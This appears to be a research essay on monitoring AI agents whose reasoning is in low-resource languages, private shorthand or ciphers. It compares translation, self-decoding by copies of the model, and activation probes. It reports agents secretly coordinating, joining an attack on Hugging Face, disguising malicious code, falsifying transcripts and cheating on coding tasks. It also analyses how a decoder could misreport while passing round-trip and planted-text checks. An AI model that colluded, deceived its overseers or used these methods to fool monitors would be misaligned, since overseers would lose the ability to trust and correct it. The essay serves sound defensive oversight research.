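Agent monitors are often language models that follow written instructions, so Meta's results for Llama 3.1 8B as a judge may be more relevant than those for the classifiers. The model labelled each text as toxic or not, either in its original language or after translating it into English. Translation improved the model's accuracy only slightly overall, but it helped in six of the seven low-resource languages. Translation had helped the classifiers least in such languages.

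The same model translated and judged the text, so it must have been able to get more information from the original than it used when judging it directly. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that a model usually answered more accurately when they gave it chains of thought translated from Swahili or Telugu into English than when they gave it the originals. A monitor may therefore benefit from translating a text itself before judging it.

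A small English classifier reading the same translations beat the judge in six of the seven low-resource languages. *Translate, then Detect* tested only one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024. A stronger current model would probably read the original text better and gain less from translation.

### The penalty for translated memes

By contrast, *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven models it tested did best on hateful memes with their original captions, and that translating the captions into English lowered the F1 score. The models read both images and text. The memes came from Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish sources, and the researchers used Google Translate to put each caption into the other five languages.

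Translation can create a false alarm. In one example, Google translated the caption of an Arabic meme about a couple's argument as "You made me hate girls." In context, the Arabic is closer to "you've scared me off dating", but the English version combines "hate" with a group of people, and the model flagged it. Translation also hid evidence, often by removing signs of sarcasm from Bengali captions and turning Arabic dialect and regional political references into neutral English.

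Mistranslation probably doesn't explain the whole penalty. Native speakers rated 50 captions for each of nine language pairs on a four-point scale, and gave German captions translated into English a perfect 4 for meaning. The penalty still appeared for the German memes, although there were only 179 of them. Google translated only the captions, not any words inside the images, so a model could see an English caption next to Arabic writing. This mismatch may have confused the models, as it seems to have confused some of the agent monitors that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested.

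The meme study and Meta's study also differ in what they compare translation with. Meta's classifiers often did poorly on the original text, especially when they were trained on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues used large general-purpose models on six languages with a fair amount of training text, so it was harder for translation to improve on the results from the original text. That fits the break-even calculation, but it doesn't explain why translation also hurt the weaker models in the meme study, which had trouble with several of the original languages.

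A high resource level did not guarantee a good translation. The native speakers gave English translations of Spanish captions an average score of 2.89 for meaning, lower than the 3.00 they gave translations of Bengali captions. The Spanish memes came from Mexico and used a lot of local slang. Resource level is probably a better guide to translation quality for standard prose than for jokes and insults.

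Monitoring text in its original language has problems too. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini its instructions in Arabic instead of English, its false-positive rate on Arabic memes rose from 22% to 57%, while the share of hateful memes it missed fell from 14% to 7%. They recommend combining small models trained on local material with a large general model, but did not test this combination.

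### What translators lose and add

Slang and indirect insults are hard to translate because their meaning depends on shared knowledge. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) notes that implicit or context-dependent abuse in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, may disappear in translation. Agents use less slang than people on social media, but they hedge. If an agent writes "I'm probably allowed to open this file" before opening a file, and the translator leaves out "probably", the monitor won't see that the agent had doubts.

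Translators also tend to tidy up odd text. Nishimwe and colleagues describe five things a translator can do with unusual text, such as repeated letters, odd capitals and profanity: correct it, copy it, find an equivalent, leave it out, or replace it with something milder. They studied four sets of human translations that followed different rules. The most and least corrective sets agreed on how to treat only five of 12 kinds of unusual text. Earlier research they cite found that language models tend to correct such text without being asked.

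A translation that corrects odd wording is easier to read, but the monitor may need to see that wording. If a model's reasoning used a word like "watchers" in a private sense, as o3's did, a translator could choose "observers" in one message and "guards" in the next. Each choice would sound natural, and the monitor would no longer see that the same strange word recurred. Likewise, a translator that deleted repeated phrases would remove a sign that the reasoning had started to break down. Making the wording milder is even more dangerous, because it lowers the scores of texts that should score high.

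Instructions can reduce these losses. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, translations scored better when the prompt contained the rules that the human translators had followed. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested instructions about a translation's audience and purpose. A 12-billion-parameter language model translated about as well as NLLB, which can't follow instructions, but did much better than NLLB when given these instructions. Its lead in how well the translation suited its purpose was largest for conversation (29.6 points) and social media comments (21.1 points). A 4-billion-parameter model was clearly worse than NLLB, and instructions left it further behind in Ukrainian and Javanese because they led to more serious failures. A developer who tells a translator to preserve hedges, repetition and strange words therefore needs a model that can follow such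 instructions.

Translators sometimes have to add content. A Japanese sentence can leave out its subject, so "deleted the log" might refer to the agent, the user or an automatic script. English normally requires a subject, and a translator that writes "I deleted the log" attributes the deletion to the agent when the original left this open. Shorthand causes the same problem. A translator that expanded "f again" into "I will read the file again" would have invented the verb, which is the detail the monitor most needs. The translator could mark such additions, for example with brackets.

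The assumed rate, at which 4% of harmless texts become alarming, is probably too high for ordinary prose. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) checked whether translation made text more toxic in 207 languages, using sentences that professionals had written to be harmless. It concluded that NLLB, Gemma 3 27B and Meta's new translation models all reliably preserved the source's level of toxicity. The test sentences contained none of the slang or sarcasm that caused problems in the memes, so the rate could be well above 4% in some kinds of conversation.

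A language model may also follow instructions in the text it is supposed to translate. Transcripts contain many instructions, such as the user's requests and the agent's messages to other agents, and a translator might answer a question in the text instead of translating it. The translation prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tells the model to treat the source strictly as plain text and not to follow any instructions inside it. The prompt also requires a fixed output format, which makes some failures easier to detect. A dedicated translation model such as NLLB is less likely to follow instructions in the text, but a developer can't instruct it to preserve unusual wording.

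These distortions are harder to notice than a refusal because the result can be fluent English. Quality estimators such as COMETKiwi estimate how good a translation is without a human translation for comparison, and a pipeline could send low-scoring texts to review. Translating the English back into the original language and comparing the two versions can also reveal lost content, but neither check is reliable in a language that the checking model reads badly. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes building a translator for encoded reasoning from a copy of the overseen system, but that translator may be less trustworthy than an independent one.

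### From toxic posts to an agent's reasoning

Neither Meta's study nor the meme study included agents, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe translating requests for agent monitors as an untested idea. Toxicity results apply best to misbehaviour that a few words reveal, such as a threatening message from an agent. They apply less well to a long series of actions that are harmful only in combination.

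Longer text can help or hurt a monitor that reads translations. If an agent mentions its plan twice, and each mention has an independent 80% chance of surviving translation, at least one survives 96% of the time. But if the monitor has to connect two facts, such as a rule against opening a file and a later remark that the agent opened it, both survive only 64% of the time, which is below the 71% needed to beat the native monitor. A translator that handles each message separately may also use different names for the same file or person, so the monitor could miss the connection even if both facts survive.

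Agents also leave evidence that needs no translation, such as a command that deletes a file. Translation therefore matters less for plainly harmful actions than for abusive posts, where the words are the only evidence.

The English paraphrases in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment roughly indicate how much accurately translating the user's request could help, because a request translated into English is like a paraphrase of what an English speaker might have written. Paraphrases changed 1.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts beyond random variation, compared with 3.4% for requests in other languages. For ShieldAgent, the figures were 3.5% and 7.7%. Accurate translation might therefore remove more than half of the instability in all four monitors built specifically to judge agents.

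More stable verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps when the request was in English, and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in each of the other five languages, with no significant loss of recall. Translating those requests into English would probably bring back the extra false alarms. A translation step can at best make a monitor behave as it does in English, so a developer should first check that the monitor works well enough in English.

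## Letting the overseen system decode its own output

Self-decoding means having the overseen system, or another copy of it, translate or explain its own output. Many models can translate Swahili, but a shorthand that emerged in one model's training may be readable only by that model. The overseen system may therefore be the best translator of such text, but if it has done something wrong, it also has an incentive to misreport what the text means.

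Copies of a model seem to understand one another's messages well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and some of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One wrote a request for help that contained little more than a task name, a bug number and the words "no consumer, seek idea". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A reader's comment on the essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* suggests that if a model's odd dialect means something to the model, another instance might translate it on request.

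### Leniency without deception

A model can misreport its own work without intending to deceive. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had 10 models rate actions such as code changes and emails. The models rated the same actions either in the conversation where they had just taken them or in a new conversation where the user presented them.

When the model rated its code in a new conversation, the ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. The model was more lenient mainly toward faulty code. In one test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential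 documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the original conversation.

Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias, and letting it reason longer did not reliably remove the bias. The bias was also weak or absent when researchers inserted another model's action into the conversation as if it were the reviewing model's own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will review its own work.

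Khullar and colleagues studied ratings, so their results don't show whether a model also translates its own notes too mildly. But starting a new conversation takes little effort, so a developer who uses self-decoding should do it anyway. A new conversation wouldn't stop deliberate collusion, in which one copy covers for another. Khullar and colleagues think collusion and the bias they measured probably have different causes.

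### A translator, a monitor or a different model

A fresh copy of the overseen system can translate the strange text into English for a separate trusted monitor to score. The developer can then compare the translation with the original line by line, and the copy never decides whether to raise an alarm. But anything the copy leaves out never reaches the monitor.

If the copy acts as the monitor, it can judge the text directly, including anything hard to put into English. In one experiment, models trained on an encoding usually judged encoded text better than models without that training, though imperfectly. It did not test whether copies would collude. A colluding monitor is harder to catch than a colluding translator, because a low suspicion score gives the developer little to check.

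Training may reduce collusion once a developer has caught an example. In *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026), training a colluding monitor on 300 honest reviews of one kind of misbehaviour cut its approval of four other kinds from 91% to 16–18%, slightly below the 18–25% that ordinary models missed. But someone has to know what the reviewed text means to write honest reviews of it.

A different strong model has no copies of itself to protect, but it has to work out the notation from context. It may also be lenient towards related models. A 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, cited by Khullar and colleagues, found that models favour the outputs of systems with a similar architecture. A model from another company would be more independent, but developers may not want to show their models' reasoning to a competitor. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 raw reasoning snippets.

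### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much investigators may have to rely on a model they can't fully trust. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could read only a small part of this themselves, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. These agents used about $400,000 of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages.

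Sol was mostly reading the work of a different OpenAI model. About 95% of the attacking agents were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of Sol. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set, 122 came from Sol. METR could not question the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. A developer who wants to use self-decoding after a serious incident may face the same problem, because the model best able to read the transcripts may no longer be safe to run.

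The investigators wrote, "We cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied". They were concerned because Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and because reading the transcripts might have given it the idea of colluding. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

They did notice that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission and the submitting agent might have believed that the code's owner had too. METR found no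 evidence that either Sol agent had understated the deception on purpose.

Sol also made ordinary mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one chart and invented differences between two datasets. A search for agents that had falsified parts of their transcripts found 96 but missed several that the investigators knew about from other evidence.

The investigators changed their prompts when the results were poor and checked selected passages by hand. To find out whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and had Sol look for the exact action that sent each one. Sol found the action for 93 of them. They also used Sol to help reconstruct when each action took place, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The reconstructed times were within seconds or a few minutes of the true ones.

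The investigators used the message search and the timestamps to check claims against a record. It was harder to check whether Sol had correctly explained what an agent *meant*, because both the messages and the reasoning were difficult to follow without a lot of context. Where METR paraphrased an agent's reasoning, it put angle brackets around the parts whose meaning it wasn't sure of, and it said that it didn't know what one agent meant by binding "the forge". A developer could require any decoder to flag its uncertainty in the same way, so that readers don't mistake guesses for translations.

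### Translating back

Translating the English back into the original notation doesn't show that the English is honest if the same model translates in both directions. Suppose an agent writes "watchers asleep" in its notes, meaning that nobody is checking the log, and the decoder translates this as "the process is idle". When the developer asks the same model to turn "the process is idle" back into the notation, it can return "watchers asleep". The result matches the original notes even though the English translation is false.

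This works for any consistent set of false meanings. Let D be the honest translation of the notation into English, E the honest translation back, and π a rule that swaps each meaning for another. A dishonest decoder applies π after D, and a dishonest encoder reverses π before applying E. For any text t, the round trip gives

E(π⁻¹(π(D(t)))) = E(D(t)) = t

The developer gets the original text back whether the decoder is honest or not.

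Giving the return translation to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the original is somewhat better. The copy can't repeat the original, so the round trip may reveal a missing sentence or a random mistake. But copies of one model are likely to use the same euphemisms, which could survive both translations. The developer could use an unrelated model for the return translation from Gaelic, but there may be no other model that knows a private code.

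### Planted texts

A developer can also mix texts whose meaning it knows into the decoder's work and see how the decoder translates them. If the decoder misreports each of these planted texts with probability p, the chance that it misreports none of n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n. If the decoder misreports none of 300 planted texts, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that its rate of misreporting is at most about 1%. A single misreport among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

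The limit applies only to texts like the planted ones. A decoder that wants to protect another copy has no reason to misreport a harmless sentence, so the planted texts have to be incriminating. If only 30 of the 300 planted texts are incriminating, a clean result shows only that the decoder misreports at most 9.5% of such texts.

The decoder must also be unable to tell planted texts from real ones. Suppose it recognises a share d of the planted texts, translates those honestly, and misreports the rest at the same rate, m, at which it misreports real texts. The chance that a planted text exposes it is then m(1 − d), so the limit on m is the earlier limit divided by 1 − d. The table shows the highest rate of misreporting compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence.

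| Incriminating texts planted | Decoder recognises none | Decoder recognises half | Decoder recognises 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

If the decoder recognised 99% of the planted texts, even 300 clean results would be compatible with it misreporting nearly every real one.

Realistic planted texts are hard to make. Real transcripts can be millions of tokens long and full of references to earlier events, so a short invented passage may stand out. A developer could train a simple classifier to separate planted texts from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the decoder can probably tell them apart too, though the decoder may also detect differences that the classifier misses. Asking the decoder which texts are planted is less useful, because a deceptive model could falsely report that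 it can't tell.

A decoder may also lie only in rare, important cases, which planted texts are less likely to expose than routine dishonesty or carelessness. If it misreported one in 1,000 incriminating texts, testing it with 300 planted texts would have only a 26% chance of exposing this.

### No answer key for a private code

Planted texts are easy to make for a known cipher. The developer writes a sentence in English, encrypts it with the key and compares the decoder's translation with the original. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) scored its translations in a similar way, although it produced them from a model's internal activations. A separate model, Llama-70B, graded how closely each translation matched the unencrypted reasoning.

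If the overseen system writes in a private code, the developer has no key and can't write in the code. The developer could ask the system to encode some English sentences, but then the system would both write the test passages and translate them. For "I will delete the log", the system could produce an expression that it never uses when it intends to delete a log. The decoder would translate this expression correctly, and the developer would learn nothing about the one the system actually uses. Passages from the system's real work avoid this problem, but the developer has no independent way to know what they mean.

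Training a better decoder has the same problem. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes training the translator, built from a copy of the overseen system, to produce text that a monitor can use. A developer can tell whether the translator's English is clear but, without known answers, can't directly check whether it is true. Rewarding only clear and plausible translations could produce a translator that is good at making things up. The reader who proposed asking another instance for a translation also suggested training a model to explain how strange reasoning affects the output, but didn't know how to train it to give explanations that people could follow.

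A developer can work out what some words mean by changing the model's situation and seeing which words appear. For example, it could run the same tasks 200 times and tell the model in half of the runs that someone will check its work. If "watchers" appeared in 80 of those 100 runs and in only 5 of the others, the word would very likely relate to checking, even if the decoder claimed otherwise. This works for words about circumstances the developer can change, but less well for words about intentions, because the developer can't simply induce a private plan to deceive.

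Some reasoning may also be impossible for any decoder to translate well. The *Roadmap* describes "alien reasoning", which would use concepts that people don't have, and compares reading it to a layperson reading a proof in abstract mathematics. An honest decoder would have to simplify such reasoning heavily, and the developer could have trouble telling a harmless simplification from one that leaves out the important part.

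### A second decoder

A developer can compare translations from two decoders, but agreement between them is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each decoder misreports 10% of incriminating texts. If their mistakes are independent, both misreport the same text only 1% of the time. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both misreport a text is

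0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, this chance is 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, and the second decoder adds nothing. The decoders also disagree less as the correlation rises. Only one of them misreports a text 18% of the time if their mistakes are independent, 9% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, and never at a correlation of 1. A developer who sees the two decoders agree on everything can't tell whether they are both reliable or both wrong in the same way.

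Two copies of one model probably make highly correlated mistakes, especially if they get the same prompt. In METR's investigation, another Sol agent asked about the malicious code gave an even more charitable account than the first. Using different prompts, or an earlier version of the model whose language had drifted less, might reduce the correlation. But measuring the correlation also requires texts with known meanings, so with a private code the developer has to guess how independent the decoders are.

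### Comparing the translation with the next action

An agent's next actions give the developer some evidence about whether a translation is right, even for a private code. If the decoder translates an agent's notes as "delete the temporary files" and the agent then uploads the customer database, either the translation is wrong or the notes didn't reflect the agent's plan. Another comment on the essay about readable reasoning suggests that developers should routinely report how well a model's actions can be predicted from what it says it is about to do. Developers could test a decoder in the same way, by measuring how well its translations predict the agent's actions.

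The developer would give a separate model the earlier part of the transcript and ask how likely various next actions are, first without the translation and then with it. If a is the action that the agent actually took, the value of the translation is

gain = log p(a | earlier transcript, translation) − log p(a | earlier transcript)

If the translation raises the probability of the actual action from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. A drop from 0.2 to 0.02 gives a gain of about −2.3. The decoder must translate the notes before it sees the action, because otherwise it could invent a translation that fits.

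An average over many steps can hide a rare lie. If a decoder has a gain of 1.4 on 99 routine steps and −2.3 on one step where it covers up a theft, its average gain is still 1.36. The developer should look closely at the steps where the translation made the agent's actual action seem less likely. Some of these steps will be harmless, since an agent may write a plan and then abandon it.

The test is much better at catching false accounts of what the agent will do than of why. The agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face described it as temporary network diagnostics. If a decoder had translated that agent's notes as "submit the diagnostics", the translation would have predicted the submission correctly but hidden its purpose. To catch this, the monitor has to read the submitted code too. A decoder could also leave out a phrase such as "before anyone notices" without changing which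 action seems most likely.

### Acting on an unverified translation

A developer who can't verify a decoder can still use its translations, but should give less weight to innocent translations than to incriminating ones. A system that is protecting a copy of itself has no obvious reason to make the copy look guilty, so an incriminating translation is worth investigating even if the decoder is untrusted.

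Suppose 100 of 10,000 strange passages are incriminating. The decoder reveals 60 of them, but through ordinary mistakes it also makes 99 of the 9,900 harmless passages look incriminating. An incriminating translation then raises the probability that a passage is incriminating from 1% to about 38%, which is enough to justify checking the logs or asking a person to look.

About 0.4% of the passages with an innocent translation are still incriminating, down from 1% before decoding, but this assumes that the decoder reveals 60% of the incriminating passages. If the decoder covered up all of them, the rate would stay at about 1%. With a private code, the developer may have no way to measure how many the decoder reveals, so it shouldn't relax its other checks just because a copy of the system says the text is harmless.

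## Reading internal activations instead of words

A decoder can misreport what an agent wrote, by mistake or on purpose. A developer with access to the agent's network can avoid translation by examining its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes each token. A probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a suspicion score. OpenAI's monitoring system already screens some traffic with probes.

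### From activations to a score

The simplest probe is linear:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network for one token, often the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, this list has 3,584 numbers. The list w contains the probe's weight for each activation. The product w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and adding the constant b gives the total z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if h were (2, 1), with w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, z would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score would be 0.82.

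Developers find w and b by running examples labelled harmful or harmless through the network and choosing the values that best separate the two groups. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score rises as h moves along it. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds at each layer, and only later turned them into monitors.

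A probe takes little extra compute because the overseen system has already computed the activations. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with 262,000 weights. On conversations about dangerous biology, it did about as well as a fine-tuned classifier that added some 90 million weights, but it did worse on a broader set of high-stakes conversations.

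### Why one direction might work in many languages

Language models partly share representations across languages. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measured this in Llama 3.3 70B. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations for English sentences were to those for their translations, then subtracted the similarity between unrelated sentences. The difference was largest at layer 57 of 81. If that layer represents "delete the log" similarly in English and Gaelic, a direction learned from English examples should also work in Gaelic.

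A probe on the overseen system can use that system's own interpretation of a text, even one written in the system's own shorthand, so it can catch content that a text monitor can't interpret. This advantage disappears if the developer attaches the probe to a small monitor that reads Gaelic badly.

### Easy and hard tests of transfer

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* gives the most encouraging results. Three models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The researchers tested whether the models had failed to recognise the harm or had recognised it and answered anyway. They used the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages as their direction. In most of the 23 languages, this direction separated harmful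 prompts from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.85, even where the models rarely refused.

Scores for harmful prompts were lower in the low-resource languages, but one or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

The harmless prompts in that study were plainly harmless. Balani and Panda (2026) showed how much this matters in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes only on English and tested them in nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from an unrelated collection, and prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.69. The hard test used XSTest, whose harmless requests are worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Length was barely better than chance on that test, with an AUC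 of 0.53. The table shows the probes' AUC for two models in seven of the languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
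| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Amharic, the probe almost perfectly separated harmful requests from unrelated instructions, but it did little better than guessing when the harmless requests were worded similarly. Its AUC on this harder test was 0.56, too low for any new threshold to make it useful. The harder test is also closer to an agent monitor's job, because honest agents routinely delete files and handle passwords.

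Bad translation might explain part of the drop. A small model translated all the prompts, and if it had rendered "kill" with a word used only for people, it would have spoiled the frozen-program question. Balani and Panda checked by translating the prompts back into English. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts came back about equally close to the original, but AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. However, the same model translated in both directions, so some errors may have cancelled out. Tokenization may also contribute. Once the analysis accounted for both translation quality and tokens per word, resource level no longer had a significant effect, though nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

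They also read every language at the layer that worked best in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), which studied Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in one Qwen model, reports signs that the best match between languages can occur at a different layer. Probes tuned to each language might therefore recover more than the table shows.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained in each language:

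retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the average activation for harmful English prompts minus the average for safe ones, and r_ℓ is the same difference in the other language. If harmful English prompts lie 10 units further along the English direction than safe ones, a retained share of 10% means the gap is 1 unit in the other language.

The share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model (Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5). The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the translated prompts to suit the local culture made no consistent difference.

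A probe can still work with a small gap if scores vary little within each class. But in half of the combinations the share was negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than safe ones. This conflicts with the near-perfect results that Balani and Panda got on their easy test in Swahili and Amharic with a Qwen2.5 model. The studies used different prompts, and Oppong and colleagues used translations that native speakers had corrected. Du and colleagues found that models handle machine translations better than human ones, so uncorrected translations may make transfer look better than it is.

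These four studies concern harmful requests. A monitor also has to detect deception, and *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.0. The result held when the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length as the prompts for lies. But the test covered only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, facts about capital cities and high-resource languages. The probe may also have detected some other difference between the two kinds of prompt.

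### Ciphers and other encodings

He and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on ordinary text would work on five simple ciphers. When the underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't read the ciphers, the probe's AUC was about 0.60. After further training taught the model to read them, the unchanged probe's AUC rose as high as 0.989, close to the 0.999 on plain text. The result supports the idea that a probe can use whatever its model understands, at least for ciphers that encode ordinary English letter by letter.

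Verma and colleagues covered more languages and encodings, using a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They trained it on translated examples in half of 73 languages (53 natural languages and 20 ciphers). Its accuracy averaged 86.2% in the natural languages and 73.1% in the ciphers. Across the languages left out of training, it averaged 81.9%. The network was generally more accurate in languages where the underlying model was better at an unrelated task, judging whether a text was positive or negative.

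These averages overstate the classifier's performance because some of the test sets, such as AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts. Accuracy on those sets measures only recall, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. On two sets that also contain harmless text, the actual classifier's accuracy was about 77% and 75%, slightly below that of PolyGuard, which reads the text itself.

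When requests were embedded in Python code, a version of the classifier trained on ordinary English was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. With fewer than five examples of the new format, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so this was another easy test.

None of these experiments applied a probe to an agent's reasoning in a low-resource language, words whose meanings have drifted, such as o3's "watchers", compressed notes, or programs in a rare programming language. It is unknown how well probes trained on ordinary English would work in these cases.

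### When the written reasoning looks innocent

A probe might also help when the reasoning is in plain English but no longer mentions the misbehaviour. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (ICML 2026) examined open models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while writing reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. It used two environments, one where an honest solution was possible and one where the model could earn its reward only by cheating. Linear probes on the models' activations during reasoning still had high recall after the text monitor had stopped catching the cheating.

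That recall is hard to judge without the false-positive rate. These models had learned to satisfy a monitor that read text, and a model under pressure from a probe might change its activations as well. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their probe against attempts to evade it, and they cite evidence that models can learn to evade activation monitors.

### Access, examples and updates

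A probe needs access to the activations, which in practice means access to the model's weights. A company that rents a closed model over the internet can't build a probe for it. The company could run the agent's transcripts through an open model and probe that model instead, but the probe would depend on how well the open model reads the agent's language.

Training also requires labelled examples of each kind of misbehaviour. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* tested ways of monitoring reasoning on five tasks, including detecting flattery and unusual answers. Methods trained on data for the specific task did well, while general-purpose ones had trouble. If an agent writes in a private code, a developer can't label examples by reading them, but can sometimes label them by what the agent did. For example, if software tests show that the agent cheated on a task, its activations from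 that task can serve as an example of cheating.

A probe can learn to react to words that accompany harm rather than to the harm itself. He and colleagues found that probes scoring a conversation token by token often raise false alarms over technical terms in harmless biology discussions, because a few high scores are enough to trigger an alarm. Their own probe averages scores within 16-token windows, then averages the eight highest window scores. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raised recall by about 36% compared with strong earlier probes, though long technical conversations still caused mistakes. The window size would also need testing in each language, because 16 tokens hold about 12 English words but only about three Malayalam words with the Indic project's original tokenizer.

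Updating the overseen system can also weaken a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), however, probes trained on base models from four families had a similar AUC on two successors of each, a reasoning model and a chat model. This held even though the extra training had rotated the direction for harm by up to 35°.

Recall can fall sharply even when AUC barely changes. In the earlier example of a monitor with 75% recall and 1% false positives, the average scores for harmful and harmless texts were 3 standard deviations apart. If the direction rotated by 35° and scores varied equally in every direction, the old probe would capture cos 35°, or 82%, of that distance. AUC would fall from 0.98 to 0.96, but recall at the same threshold would fall from 75% to 55%.

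Thresholds don't carry over well between datasets either. On an independent dataset, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer* flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

A larger change to the model requires a new probe. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that probes trained on Mistral and Llama chat models had AUCs of only 0.72 and 0.70 on the corresponding base models. Across four model families, the probes' weights had almost nothing in common.

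### Turning activations into words

A probe can only answer the question its developer trained it on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a more open-ended tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists words that the model is disposed to say now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones:

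J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

J_ℓ is averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts, so it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than any one context. Multiplying the current activations by J_ℓ estimates their effect on the final layer. The model's output step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

The lens can reveal steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The lens could be useful with a system like GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes leaves its chain of thought empty.

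Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model says. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped the direction for its choice with the direction for another item. After they replaced soccer with rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Across many categories, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

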